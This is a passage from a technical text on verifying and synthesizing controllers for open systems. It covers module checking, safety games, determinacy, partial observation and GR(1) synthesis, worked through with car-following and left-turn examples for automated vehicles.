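From every reachable state, some path must lead to a reset, but the formula does not require the system ever to take that path. In CTL*, a more expressive logic, path quantifiers and temporal operators can be combined freely.

A model of a driverless vehicle might have four states: Driving, Fault, Waiting and Reset. The vehicle can keep driving or develop a fault. After a fault, it waits for a remote operator to confirm a reset. If the operator confirms, the model moves from Waiting to Reset, and otherwise it stays in Waiting. After a reset, the vehicle drives again. An ordinary model checker finds that AG EF reset holds, because the model has a path to Reset from every state. But if the operator never confirms, the vehicle can never reset.

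Kupferman and colleagues compare two drinks machines with the same tree of possible executions. One selects tea or coffee itself, while the other lets the customer choose. Existing model checkers returned the same result for both.

Module checking divides the model's states into system states and environment states, according to which of the two chooses the next move. It then unfolds the model into an infinite tree that contains every possible execution. Each environment corresponds to a way of pruning this tree. At each environment state, it may cut off some branches but must leave at least one. All branches at system states remain. A module satisfies a formula only if the formula holds in every tree that pruning can produce.

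At a choice between tea and coffee, the environment can keep both branches, only tea or only coffee. It can prune differently each time the machine returns to this choice, so even this small model produces infinitely many trees. Ordinary model checking examines only the tree with nothing removed.

A formula that holds in every pruned tree also holds in the complete tree, which is one of them, but a formula that holds in the complete tree can fail in another pruned tree. A module may also satisfy neither a formula nor its negation. For the vehicle, neither AG EF reset nor its negation holds for every environment, because the formula is false with an operator who never confirms and true with one who might.

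### What module checking costs

Kupferman and colleagues prove that module checking is EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*. An EXPTIME-complete problem is one that an algorithm can solve in exponential time and that is at least as hard as every other problem of this kind, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time in all cases. For 2EXPTIME, the exponent is itself exponential. Ordinary model checking is much cheaper:

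| Logic | Ordinary model checking | Module checking |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | the same problem |
| CTL | linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL* | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

(PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest among those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.)

The upper bound comes from automata that read infinite trees. One automaton accepts exactly the trees that pruning can produce, and another accepts the trees that violate the formula. The module satisfies the formula if the two automata accept no tree in common. For CTL, the running time is polynomial in the size of the module and exponential only in the length of the formula, so checking a short formula may still be practical for a large system.

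The lower bound comes from reducing CTL satisfiability to module checking. Suppose the formula has one proposition, q. The construction starts with a set of system states, each with an arrow to every state in the set. Each system state also has an arrow to its own "ghost", an environment state with one arrow to a state where q is true and another to a state where q is false. q counts as true in the original system state exactly when the environment keeps the ghost's arrow to the state where q is true.

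The environment can produce every possible labelling of the tree by pruning at the ghosts. Some environment makes the translated formula true exactly when the original formula is satisfiable. Module checking is therefore at least as hard as satisfiability, which is EXPTIME-complete for CTL.

Many useful properties can be checked without this extra computation. If a formula contains no claim that some path exists, module checking and ordinary model checking give the same answer. Kupferman and colleagues also show that module checking can be done in linear time for EF p and AG EF p, where p is a condition on a single state. For example, "a reset always stays possible" has the form AG EF p.

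One way to check this requirement is to mark every state from which a reset stays possible whatever the environment does. The procedure starts by marking Reset, then repeatedly marks any system state with at least one arrow to a marked state and any environment state whose arrows all lead to marked states. When no more states qualify, the environment can prevent a reset from any unmarked state. The requirement holds if the system cannot reach an unmarked state.

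For the vehicle, this procedure marks only Reset. It does not mark Waiting because one of Waiting's arrows leads back to Waiting, and Fault and Driving then have no arrow to a marked state. The designer can fix the model by adding a time limit. If the operator does not respond in time, the vehicle moves to a new system state, Timeout, from which it can reset itself. The procedure now marks Timeout, Waiting, Fault and Driving in turn, so a reset stays possible whatever the operator does.

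### Other kinds of environment

Pruning treats the environment as a rule that permits or forbids moves. In *Robust Satisfaction*, Kupferman and Vardi allow the environment to be another open system, with hidden states and choices of its own. They call a property robust if it holds no matter which such environment the system runs with.

Their cash machine, which lets each customer deposit or withdraw money, shows why this can make a difference. Consider the property that either the machine can take in money next in every state that may follow the customer's arrival, or it can pay out money next in every such state. Only one state follows the arrival in the machine's diagram, and pruning must leave at least one of that state's two continuations, so the property holds however the environment prunes the tree.

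Now suppose each customer has already decided before reaching the machine. After an arrival, either only a deposit is possible or only a withdrawal is, but the machine is in the same state in both cases. The property is therefore false, and pruning alone could not reveal this because it cannot split one state of the machine into two.

Kupferman and Vardi show that the extra generality of robust checking makes no difference for LTL or for other requirements that concern all paths. Module checking is also enough for formulas that claim only that some path exists. Only formulas that mix both kinds of requirement may need robust checking, and deciding whether a CTL formula is mixed is itself EXPTIME-complete. Robust checking has the same complexity classes as module checking for CTL and CTL*, but its running time is exponential in the size of the system as well as in the length of the formula.

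An environment may also lack the information it would need to cause the worst case. A pedestrian, for example, cannot see that a car's sensor has failed and so cannot choose to step out at that moment. In *Module Checking Revisited*, Kupferman and Vardi require the environment to behave identically in situations that look identical to it. This rules out some environments, so a system may satisfy more properties, but the running time again becomes exponential in the size of the system. For LTL specifications, the restriction changes neither the result nor the running time.

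Module checking resembles a game between the system and its environment. Godefroid, in *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking*, describes it as a way to check adversarial properties, such as whether a malicious agent has a winning strategy. But the resemblance has limits, as a comparison with alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) shows. ATL formulas state what a group of agents can enforce, and Jamroga and Murano (2014) compare the two approaches in *On Module Checking and Strategies*. Model checking for ATL is P-complete, so an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, while module checking for CTL is EXPTIME-complete. This difference counts against what researchers commonly believed, that ATL model checking included CTL module checking as a special case.

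Jamroga and Murano trace the difference to two features of module checking that ordinary ATL lacks. First, the environment can leave several moves open instead of selecting one. Second, its choice is fixed for the whole formula, so the same pruned tree applies to every part, whereas ATL lets agents choose a new strategy each time the formula refers to what they can enforce. Jamroga and Murano prove that ATL cannot express module checking without these additions.

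### The environment as a component

Leslie Lamport defends the use of closed models for verification. An open-system specification has the form "E implies M", which means that if the environment behaves as E describes, the system behaves as M describes. A complete-system specification has the form "E and M", and describes the environment and the system as two components of one closed system. To verify a property P, the designer has to prove that E and M together imply P.

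Lamport argues that splitting a closed system into open components makes it harder to prove correct. Each component then needs its own assumption about the others, and the designer has to prove that the others satisfy it. He gives the example of mutual exclusion, in which two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time. The assumption one process needs about the other is far more complicated than the facts needed to prove the whole algorithm correct. He considers splitting a system worthwhile when different people have to implement the parts.

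A complete-system specification is closed, but it can still model an unpredictable environment. For the left turn, E can state that at each step the oncoming car either stays in its cell or advances. The combined model then has no exogenous inputs, but it includes every pause the car could make. The Spin model of Alice's software had the same structure, with the organisers as a component that could send commands. For verifying an LTL property, such a model works as well as an open one.

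In synthesis, the designer is looking for M, and including the environment in the model does not solve the problem. Suppose a planner searches for a path that satisfies both E and the left-turn specification. E allows the oncoming car to pause, but also allows it to advance at every step, so the search can again return c7, c8, c8, c4, c9, with an oncoming car that never pauses. The model now contains the three behaviours that end in a collision, but the planner still does not account for them because it needs to find only one path that satisfies both formulas.

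"E and M" describes a set of joint behaviours, which does not show whether the system or its environment caused each step. In their work on realizability, Lamport and Martín Abadi therefore attribute each step to one or the other, and a strategy may choose only the system's steps.

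## Safety as a game against the environment

Reactive synthesis treats the controller and its environment as two players in a game to keep track of who chooses each step. The controller tries to satisfy the specification, and the environment tries to violate it. A winning strategy works against every sequence of moves the model allows, whether those moves come from drivers who are hostile, careless, confused or considerate.

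### A game between two cars

A safety game has a finite set of states S and a subset F of safe states. In state s, the controller picks an action a from the available actions A(s). The environment then picks the next state from Post(s, a), the set of states that can follow. The controller wins if the play stays in F forever. Otherwise the environment wins, after finitely many steps, when the play first leaves F.

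Suppose our car follows another car along a single lane of cells. Our car's speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it chooses a new speed v′ that differs from v by at most 1 and moves v′ cells, while the car ahead moves e = 0, 1 or 2 cells. The gap g is the number of cells from our car to the car ahead, so at a gap of 1 they occupy neighbouring cells. The new gap is

g′ = min(6, g + e − v′),

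and a gap below 1 is a crash. The value 6 stands for "6 or more", which keeps the model finite. Treating a longer gap as 6 can only make the result more cautious. The car ahead may stop dead at any moment, since the model puts no limit on its braking.

Four speeds and six gaps give 24 safe states. The question is from how many of them our car can avoid a crash forever.

### Removing states until nothing changes

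The main operation takes a set of states Y and returns its controllable predecessor, which contains every state where some action keeps all outcomes inside Y:

CPre(Y) = {s ∈ S : some a ∈ A(s) has Post(s, a) ⊆ Y}.

The algorithm starts with all the safe states. In each round it removes the states from which no action is certain to stay in the current set:

W₀ = F, Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∩ CPre(Wᵢ).

The iteration stops when a round removes no states. This must happen if there are finitely many states, because every earlier round removes at least one. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) applies the same iteration to a more general class of games, for which it may run forever.

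Wᵢ contains the states from which the controller can guarantee i safe steps. The final set W satisfies W = F ∩ CPre(W), so it is a fixpoint, which means that applying the operation again leaves it unchanged. It is also the greatest fixpoint because it contains every other fixpoint. If Y is a fixpoint, each of its states has an action that leads only to states in Y, so no round can be the first to remove one of Y's states.

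In the car-following game, each state requires only one check. Our car's best action is always to brake as hard as possible, because a lower speed leaves a longer gap and makes later braking easier. The worst move by the car ahead is to stand still. If our car is at speed 3, it therefore slows to 2 and loses 2 cells of gap. At speed 2, it slows to 1 and loses 1 cell.

The table shows the smallest gap that survives each round.

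| Round | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

In round 1, a car at speed 3 needs a gap of 3, because it moves 2 cells and must have at least 1 left. In round 2 it needs a gap of 4, because after moving 2 cells it will be at speed 2, which now requires a gap of 2. Round 3 changes nothing, so the algorithm stops with 20 of the 24 states remaining.

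A direct calculation gives the same answer. A car that brakes fully from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 cells before it stops. Adding the 1 cell that must remain gives 1, 1, 2 and 4 cells for speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3.

In a closed model where the car ahead always moves 2 cells, all 24 states are safe. Even at speed 3 with a gap of 1, our car can slow to 2 and keep that gap forever.

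The state with speed 3 and gap 3 shows the difference. If our car keeps its speed and the car ahead stops, they crash at once. So our car brakes, and the play continues as follows:

1. Our car slows to 2 and the car ahead stands still. The gap falls from 3 to 1.
2. Our car slows to 1 and the car ahead stands still. The gap falls from 1 to 0, which is a crash.

With the same braking in the closed model, the gap would be 3 after one step and 4 after two.

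A planner that allows for the worst case but looks only one step ahead also accepts this state, because it survives round 1. One step later, the planner has no safe move left. Yin and colleagues call short-horizon planning myopic for this reason.

### Why the remaining states are exactly the winning ones

The winning region is the set of states from which the controller has a strategy that always succeeds. To prove that the algorithm finds this region, we must show that the controller can win from every state in W and from no other state.

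Every state in W has an action whose outcomes all lie in W, because a further round would remove any state without one. If the controller takes that action, the next state is again in W whatever the environment does, so the controller can repeat the step indefinitely. Since every state in W is safe, the controller wins from any state in W.

The algorithm removes each safe state outside W in some round i. Every action in that state has at least one outcome that is unsafe or was removed in an earlier round. If the environment always picks such an outcome, the round number falls at every step, so the play reaches an unsafe state after at most i steps. For example, the algorithm removes the state with speed 3 and gap 3 in round 2, and the crash comes on the second step.

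A program can avoid rechecking every state in every round by keeping a count of the usable actions in each state. When it removes a state, it crosses out the actions that could lead there, then removes any state that has no action left. This examines each transition only once, so the running time is proportional to the number of transitions. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) states the same bound. The car-following game has only 180 combinations of state, action and reply.

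### One rule that contains every safe strategy

The winning strategy in this proof is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Avoiding unsafe states needs no memory because the current state determines which futures are possible, and there is no progress towards a goal to record. The traffic-light plan needed memory to keep track of which light was next.

Some safety formulas refer to the past, for example "after a warning, stay below speed 2 for three steps". For these formulas, the designer solves the safety game on the product of the model and a deterministic automaton that counts the steps. The strategy is memoryless on this product.

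A state may have several actions that keep the play in W. Instead of choosing one, the designer can allow them all. The resulting rule is maximally permissive, which means, as *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) defines it, that it includes every winning strategy. The proof takes two steps:

- Any strategy that uses only allowed actions stays in W, so it wins.
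- Any strategy that ever uses a forbidden action in W gives the environment a chance to leave W, after which the environment can force a violation. Such a strategy is not winning.

This rule is unique because there is only one largest set of winning strategies. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this uniqueness a classical result for safety games.

A new speed v′ is allowed for our car if the gap remaining in the worst case, g − v′, is at least the minimum gap for v′.

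| Gap | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 2 |

The car can still change its speed by only 1 per step, but every winning state has at least one allowed speed within reach. Below the limit, the car can choose its speed to save fuel or time. A shield uses the same kind of rule to block or replace another controller's unsafe actions.

Speed 3 is missing from the table because the model caps the gap at 6, not because of other drivers. The car would need a gap of 7 to choose speed 3 safely, and the model records a gap of 7 as 6. If the designer raised the cap to 7, the rule would allow speed 3 at that gap. Three of the winning states do have speed 3, but the car may only start in them and must then brake.

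Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2017) point out in *On the Relation between Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control of Non-Terminating Processes* that requirements with liveness may have no rule allowing all acceptable behaviour and nothing else. A car that must eventually cross a junction may wait for any finite time, but a rule that allows every finite wait also allows the car to wait forever.

### When the controller loses, the environment has a plan

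The proof above shows that, from every state outside W, one fixed rule for the environment, called a counterstrategy, defeats all the controller's strategies. This is stronger than saying that the controller has no winning strategy, which means only that the environment can defeat each strategy, perhaps in a different way each time.

A game is determined if, from every state, one of the two players has a winning strategy. They cannot both have one, because playing the two strategies against each other would produce a play that both players win. *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves determinacy for reachability games, in which one player tries to reach a given set of states. A safety game is a reachability game for the environment, with the unsafe states as its target. *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021) credits Donald Martin with proving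 determinacy for a much larger class of objectives, which includes every LTL formula, provided the players take turns and see everything.

Determinacy is useful when synthesis fails, because the designer gets a strategy for the environment and can play against it to see what goes wrong. In the car-following game, the counterstrategy is "stand still", so the danger is that the car ahead stops completely. If that car had to move at least 1 cell per step, our car could brake safely from speed 3 and gap 3.

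### Who moves first

Our car has had to choose its speed without knowing what the car ahead would do in the same step, whereas in the left-turn game of Wongpiromsarn and colleagues the controller sees the other car's move first. The algorithm needs only one change, to the order of the quantifiers in CPre:

- if the controller moves first, some action must be good against every move of the environment;
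- if the environment moves first, every move of the environment must have some good reply.

A controller that moves second can ignore what it sees, so it wins from at least as many states.

In the car-following game, moving second does not enlarge the winning region. A state is losing because the car ahead can stand still, and our car can do no better than brake fully, even if it sees this immediately. But moving second allows more actions. When our car sees that the car ahead is moving 2 cells, it can hold speed 2 with a gap of 2 instead of the 4 it previously needed. It can also choose speed 3 at a gap of 5 or more. These gains require sensors and brakes that respond within a single step.

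In some games, the order of moves decides who wins. Suppose a car and a van approach each other on a two-lane road, neither can stop, and they crash if both choose the same lane. The car can always avoid a crash if it chooses second, but the van can always hit it if it chooses first.

If our car and the van choose lanes at the same moment, neither has a deterministic winning strategy. The van might match any lane our car picks, and our car might avoid any lane the van picks. Bordais and colleagues use the same structure, known as matching pennies, to show that games with simultaneous moves need not be determined. If our car chooses at random, it has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving one meeting, but only a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of surviving n meetings. If the van also chooses at random, they will eventually crash with probability 1, although it is still logically possible that they never do.

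Bordais and colleagues also work out when simultaneous moves don't change who wins. They write each encounter as a table, with one player's actions as rows and the other's as columns. A table is determined if every way of marking its outcomes as good or bad for the row player produces either a row that is all good or a column that is all bad. If every table in a game is determined, the game is too, and it has the same winner as the turn-based version.

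The condition covers all objectives at once, so a game can fail it even if the order of moves does not affect who wins for a particular objective. At speed 2 and gap 4, our car's three possible speeds (rows) and the other car's three moves (columns) lead to nine different states. If only the three states along a diagonal are good, no row is all good and no column is all bad, so the condition fails. But for avoiding a crash, full braking is always the best row and standing still is always the worst column, so the order of moves does not affect who wins.

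How much harder simultaneous moves make the problem depends on the guarantee required. If safety must be certain, the designer can solve the game in linear time as though the controller moved first. In the lane example, this correctly shows that our car cannot be certain of safety. If a probability of safety is enough, the controller may have to randomise, and the computation is harder. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (2008) notes that a memoryless strategy can still achieve the best possible probability. An algorithm can decide in polynomial space whether that probability reaches a given threshold, but before that work nobody had a practical way to compute the probability with a known margin of error.

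### When the controller cannot see the whole state

All these strategies require the controller to have the exact state. Suppose our car measures its own speed exactly, but its sensor reports the gap only as "1 or 2", "3 or 4" or "5 or 6". At speed 2, a gap of 2 is winning and a gap of 1 is losing, but the sensor gives the same reading for both. If the car starts with only one reading, it can guarantee safety at speed 2 only if the gap is at least 3, and at speed 3 only if the gap is at least 5. It can therefore guarantee safety from 18 of the 24 states.

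The standard method replaces each state with the set of all states that fit what the controller has observed so far. An action is acceptable only if it works in every state of the set. The controller always knows the current set, so the resulting game has perfect information and the same iteration solves it. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) extends this construction from safety to other objectives.

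The controller now needs memory, because the set depends on earlier readings. If our car is at speed 1 and its first reading is "3 or 4", the gap may be 3, so the car must not accelerate. But if the car was at speed 2 with the reading "5 or 6" one step earlier, and then slowed to 1, the gap can have fallen by at most 1. The same reading of "3 or 4" now means the gap is 4, so speed 2 is allowed.

In this game, a set of states is winning whenever each state in it is winning, because full braking works from all of them. This is not true in general. Suppose a fallen tree blocks one of two lanes beyond a bend, and the car cannot stop in time. The car would be safe if the blocked lane were known, but no single choice of lane is safe in both cases. The hidden tree has the same effect as a van that chooses its lane at the same moment as our car.

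*Games with Imperfect Information* explains that whether the system has a deterministic winning strategy does not depend on whether the environment knows the exact position in the game. Such a strategy has to beat every sequence of moves, including those a poorly informed environment would find only by luck.

Partial observation makes the game harder to solve because the number of sets to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states. A game with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, so 30 states can produce more than a billion. The 2007 algorithm avoids listing them all. Because every subset of a winning set is also winning, it stores only the largest winning sets. For our car, four are enough, one for each speed.

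This shortcut does not remove the worst case. Reif (1984) proved in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* that the hardest games of this kind require doubly exponential time. He measured time against the length of a compact description of the game, such as a list of variables, and the number of states can already be exponential in that length.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

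Cruise control designers use the same criterion for real vehicles. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control with Road Grade Preview and V2V Communication* (2018) counts a controller as safe if it avoids a collision whatever the front vehicle does. Its robust control invariant set is the continuous counterpart of a winning region, because for every manoeuvre of the front vehicle, some control signal keeps the system in the set.

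A car-following example in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) makes a weaker claim. It also concerns a set of states in which some control input always keeps the follower at a safe distance, but the lead vehicle's speed is constant, so a proof for that model doesn't cover a lead vehicle that brakes.

The main argument for worst-case analysis is that a collision cannot be undone. Worst-case analysis also needs no estimate of how often drivers brake hard. Such estimates are difficult to obtain for rare events and can change from one road to another. The maximally permissive rule forbids only actions after which the environment could force a crash, so it is no stricter than the guarantee requires.

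Critics object that the guarantee itself is too demanding. Our car needs a gap of 4 to hold speed 2 behind another car, whereas the closed model allows a gap of 1. If cars keep four times the distance at the same speed, the road carries a quarter of the traffic. This loss of capacity affects every driver on every journey, to guard against a full stop that may almost never happen.

A single unrealistic move can also make the analysis useless. Suppose the model lets the car ahead reverse by 1 cell. Our car cannot reverse, so even if it stands still at a gap of 6, the other car can reach it in six steps. All 24 states become losing. Because the game only separates winning states from losing ones, it then treats speed 0 with a gap of 6 the same as speed 3 with a gap of 1.

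The same thing can happen by accident in continuous models. *An Adaptive-Sampling Control Framework for Constrained Linear Systems with Robust Safety Guarantees* (2026) reports that the usual iteration for cruise control returns an empty set. The state includes the lead car's speed, which must stay within bounds, but the follower's controls cannot affect it. The iteration therefore treats a change in the lead car's speed as the follower's failure. The remedy is to compute a separate safe set for each of several lead speeds.

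Some excess caution comes from giving the environment choices that belong to the controller. In *Dealing with Nondeterminism in Symbolic Control*, Kloetzer and Belta discuss a simple way to turn a control problem into a game. It lets the adversary choose every transition from any state where some input has an uncertain result, which wastes the controller's ability to choose the input. In their own method, the controller chooses the input and the adversary chooses only among that input's possible results.

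Their example also shows that a game against an adversary can extend what a controller can guarantee. They divided a plane into 14 triangles and required a system to eventually visit two of them. When they allowed only commands that each had one certain result, they found strategies that worked from 10 of the triangles. They then added commands guaranteed to lead to one of several neighbouring triangles, and let the adversary choose which. With these commands, they found strategies from all 14.

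Another objection is that other drivers also want to avoid a crash. Yin and colleagues note that another agent's objective may not be entirely opposed to the controller's. In the lane example, both drivers would agree to keep to opposite sides. The safety game cannot represent this shared interest because it specifies only which moves the van can make.

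## Synthesis for goals as well as safety, and its cost

A car waiting to turn left can avoid a collision forever by staying in c8, but then it never completes the turn. Adding the goal F(turning car in c9) makes the problem harder, because the oncoming car may drive into c4 and stop there for good.

### When the car can guarantee that it arrives

In the open model by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, the oncoming car moves first at each step and stays in c6 once it gets there. The oncoming car has seven possible cells and the turning car has four, so the model has 28 states, of which 27 are collision-free. The turning car can stay safe starting from any of those 27.

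To find the states from which it can also guarantee arrival, the algorithm works in the opposite direction from the safety iteration. It starts with the goal states and adds states instead of removing them:

R₀ = {turning car in c9}, Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ CPre(Rᵢ).

Here, CPre is the version in which the environment moves first, restricted to states without a collision. The set grows from 7 states to 13, then 18, then 22, where it stops. The result is a least fixpoint, the smallest set that contains the goal and that another round would not enlarge.

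| Turning car | Oncoming car's positions from which arrival is certain |
|---|---|
| c9 | all |
| c4 | all except c4 |
| c8 | c0, c1, c2, c5, c6 |
| c7 | c0, c1, c5, c6 |

From the other five states, the oncoming car can reach c4 first and block it. For example, if the turning car starts in c7 and the oncoming car in c2, the oncoming car can advance twice and stop. By then the turning car has reached c8 and can go no further.

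No better controller can solve this problem, so the designer has to assume limits on what the oncoming car may do. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues add the assumption GF(oncoming car in c6), which in this model means the oncoming car eventually gets through the junction. The turning car can then guarantee arrival from all 27 states. One winning strategy is to wait until the oncoming car has reached c5 or c6, then enter c4 and continue to c9. The guarantee depends on the assumption, and a badly chosen assumption can let a controller meet its specification without doing anything useful.

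### Why the automaton must be deterministic

The left turn has a single, simple goal. The method for an arbitrary LTL formula again translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the transition system and analyses the product. This analysis is a game instead of a search for a path, and using a nondeterministic automaton can give the wrong answer.

Consider this formula about a van that the controller cannot influence:

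FG(van parked) ∨ GF(van not parked)

The formula "either the van eventually parks for good, or it is away from its parking place infinitely often" is true of every possible sequence, so every controller realizes it. But a nondeterministic Büchi automaton may have to guess which half will be true. If the controller makes that guess during the game, the van driver can prove it wrong by leaving when the controller guesses that the van has parked for good, and parking when it guesses that the van will keep moving. The controller then loses the game even though it cannot violate the formula.

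A deterministic automaton has only one run for each sequence, so nobody has to guess. Making the automaton deterministic may require a different acceptance condition, since no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy FGp. Many tools use a parity automaton, which numbers each state and accepts a run if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Two states are enough for FGp. The automaton enters the state numbered 0 after each step where p holds and the state numbered 1 after each step where it doesn't. If p fails infinitely often, the highest number that occurs infinitely often is 1, so the automaton rejects the run. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use a Rabin automaton, which has a different acceptance condition but serves the same purpose.

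### A doubly exponential problem

Translating an LTL formula into a nondeterministic automaton can increase its size exponentially, and making the automaton deterministic can cause a second exponential increase. In 1989 Pnueli and Rosner proved that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so every synthesis algorithm takes doubly exponential time on some formulas.

A small example shows where the second exponential comes from. Suppose a dispatcher reads out the n-bit codes of closed roads and then asks about one code, and the controller must answer whether that road was on the list. An LTL formula can express this requirement by comparing codes bit by bit, and its length grows roughly with n². The controller has to remember which of the 2ⁿ codes it has heard, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible lists. With 5-bit codes there are 32 roads and more than 4 billion lists, so a state-machine controller needs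 more than 4 billion states.

An electronic circuit could store the same list in 32 bits. A controller with an enormous number of states can therefore have a short description, but an algorithm that constructs the states one at a time cannot take advantage of this.

### GR(1) specifications

Many requirements don't need the full generality of LTL. Efficient algorithms exist for games with the single objective Gp, Fp, GFp or FGp. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar (2006), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, extended this approach to a much larger class called GR(1), for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Its objectives have the form

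(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) implies (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

The p's are recurring assumptions about the environment, and the q's are recurring goals for the controller. The designer also provides safety rules for both sides. In the left turn, the parts are:

| Part of the specification | Left turn |
|---|---|
| Environment variable | cell of the oncoming car |
| System variable | cell of the turning car |
| Initial rule for the environment | the oncoming car starts in c0, c1 or c2 |
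| Initial rule for the system | the turning car starts in c7, c8, c4 or c9 |
| Transition rule for the environment | the oncoming car stays or advances, and remains in c6 |
| Transition rule for the system | the turning car stays or advances, and the cars never share c4 |
| Recurring assumption | GF(oncoming car in c6) |
| Recurring goal | GF(turning car in c9) |

The goal GF(turning car in c9) is equivalent to F(turning car in c9) here, because the turning car never leaves c9.

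The environment's transition rule relates the current state to the environment's next move. The system's rule can also refer to that next move, because the controller sees it before choosing its own. If the environment ever has no legal move, the controller wins.

Some formulas that aren't in GR(1) form can be rewritten in it. For example, "every request eventually gets a grant" is G(request implies F grant). The designer can add a variable, "pending", that becomes true when a request arrives and false when the controller grants it, and rewrite the goal as GF(not pending). Each added yes/no variable can double the number of states in the model. More generally, GR(1) can express any assumption or goal for which a deterministic Büchi automaton exists. It can't express a goal such as FG(parked), which has no such automaton.

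### Three nested fixpoints

The GR(1) algorithm avoids the general translation to a deterministic automaton and works directly on sets of states. Let Zⱼ be the set of states from which the controller can win if it pursues goal qⱼ next. The algorithm computes the largest sets that satisfy, for every j,

Zⱼ = μY. ⋃ᵢ νV. [(qⱼ ∩ CPre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∪ CPre(Y) ∪ (not pᵢ ∩ CPre(V))].

After the last goal, the controller returns to the first, so Zₙ₊₁ is Z₁. The symbol μ stands for a least fixpoint, which the algorithm builds up from the empty set, and ν for a greatest fixpoint, as in the safety game. Each of the three loops has its own task:

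- The outer loop, over the sets Zⱼ, makes sure that the controller can go on meeting goals forever. It removes states from which the controller cannot reach the current goal and then continue to the next.
- The middle loop, over Y, measures progress towards the current goal. In each round it adds states from which the controller can move closer.
- The inner loop, over V, finds states in which the controller can afford to wait because some assumption pᵢ does not hold at the moment. If the wait lasts forever, pᵢ never holds again, so the environment has broken its assumption and the controller wins.

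The left turn has one assumption and one goal. After the first round of the middle loop, Y contains 21 of the 27 states. In one of them, the turning car is in c8 and the oncoming car is in c4. While the oncoming car stays there, it isn't in c6, so waiting is acceptable. As soon as the oncoming car moves to c5, the turning car can enter c4 and then leave for c9.

The next three rounds bring the total to 24, 26 and 27. The last state added has the turning car in c7 and the oncoming car in c6. The assumption holds in this state, so the controller is not allowed to wait, and it needs three moves to reach its goal. The outer loop then removes nothing. Without the assumption, the inner loop finds no states in which the car may wait, and the middle loop stops at the 22 states found earlier.

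The rounds also give the controller its strategy. At each step, it moves to a state from an earlier round if it can, and otherwise waits in a state where waiting is acceptable. When it reaches a goal, it switches to the next one. It only has to store its current goal.

Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed that the running time is proportional to nmN³ for n goals, m assumptions and N states, because each of the three nested loops may need up to N rounds. In a longer paper with the same title, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2012) reduced this to the order of nmN², counting operations on whole sets of states. The saving comes from starting the inner loops from earlier results instead of the full set of states. This works because, when the outer loop removes states and the inner loops restart, each new inner result is a subset of the previous result at the same stage. For the 28 states of the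 left turn, N³ is 21,952 and N² is 784.

Both bounds are polynomial in the number of states, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Robots that respond to their sensors

*Where's Waldo?* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) used GR(1) synthesis for mobile robots that change their route in response to what they sense. The sensor readings are environment variables, while the robot's location and its actions, such as switching on a camera, are system variables. A search robot's strategy gives the next move for each combination of location and sensor readings, so the robot can stop when it finds the person it is looking for and resume the search if that person leaves.

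Models of this kind can be small. A robot that moves among ten rooms and has five yes/no sensors has 10 × 2⁵ = 320 combinations of room and readings, although each additional sensor doubles this number. On a road the number grows much faster, because the model must include where there are obstacles.

### Planning a few cells at a time

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a road network with 282 cells, each of which may or may not contain an obstacle. The vehicle must:

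- visit two marked cells again and again;
- never enter a cell that contains an obstacle;
- stay in the right lane unless an obstacle blocks it;
- enter an intersection only when it is clear.

The state consists of the vehicle's cell and the set of occupied cells, so there are 282 × 2²⁸², or about 10⁸⁷, possible states. No computer can go through them all, even with a polynomial algorithm.

Their receding-horizon method divides the task into short stages. For a single goal, the designer arranges the states in layers D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, where D₀ contains the goal and higher numbers mean a greater distance from it. Suppose the horizon is two layers. From Dᵢ, with i at least 2, the controller has to solve only this problem:

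(start in Dᵢ ∧ Φ ∧ environment assumptions) implies (GΦ ∧ safety rules ∧ F(reach Dᵢ₋₂)).

The receding-horizon invariant Φ rules out positions from which the next short problem would have no solution. In the road example, it requires roughly that obstacles never surround the vehicle, and that the vehicle is outside its travel lane only if an obstacle blocks that lane.

The vehicle can compute a new short plan before completing the current one. If it starts in D₄, it plans to reach D₂, but as soon as it enters D₃, it plans again, this time to reach D₁. If every short problem is realizable, the vehicle gets closer to the goal each time and eventually arrives, because there are only finitely many layers. Together, the solutions to these short problems guarantee the original specification.

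With a horizon of two, each short problem in the road example has at most 4,608 states (9 × 2⁹, the number for nine cells). A 2 GHz laptop with 4 GB of memory solved each problem in about 1.5 seconds.

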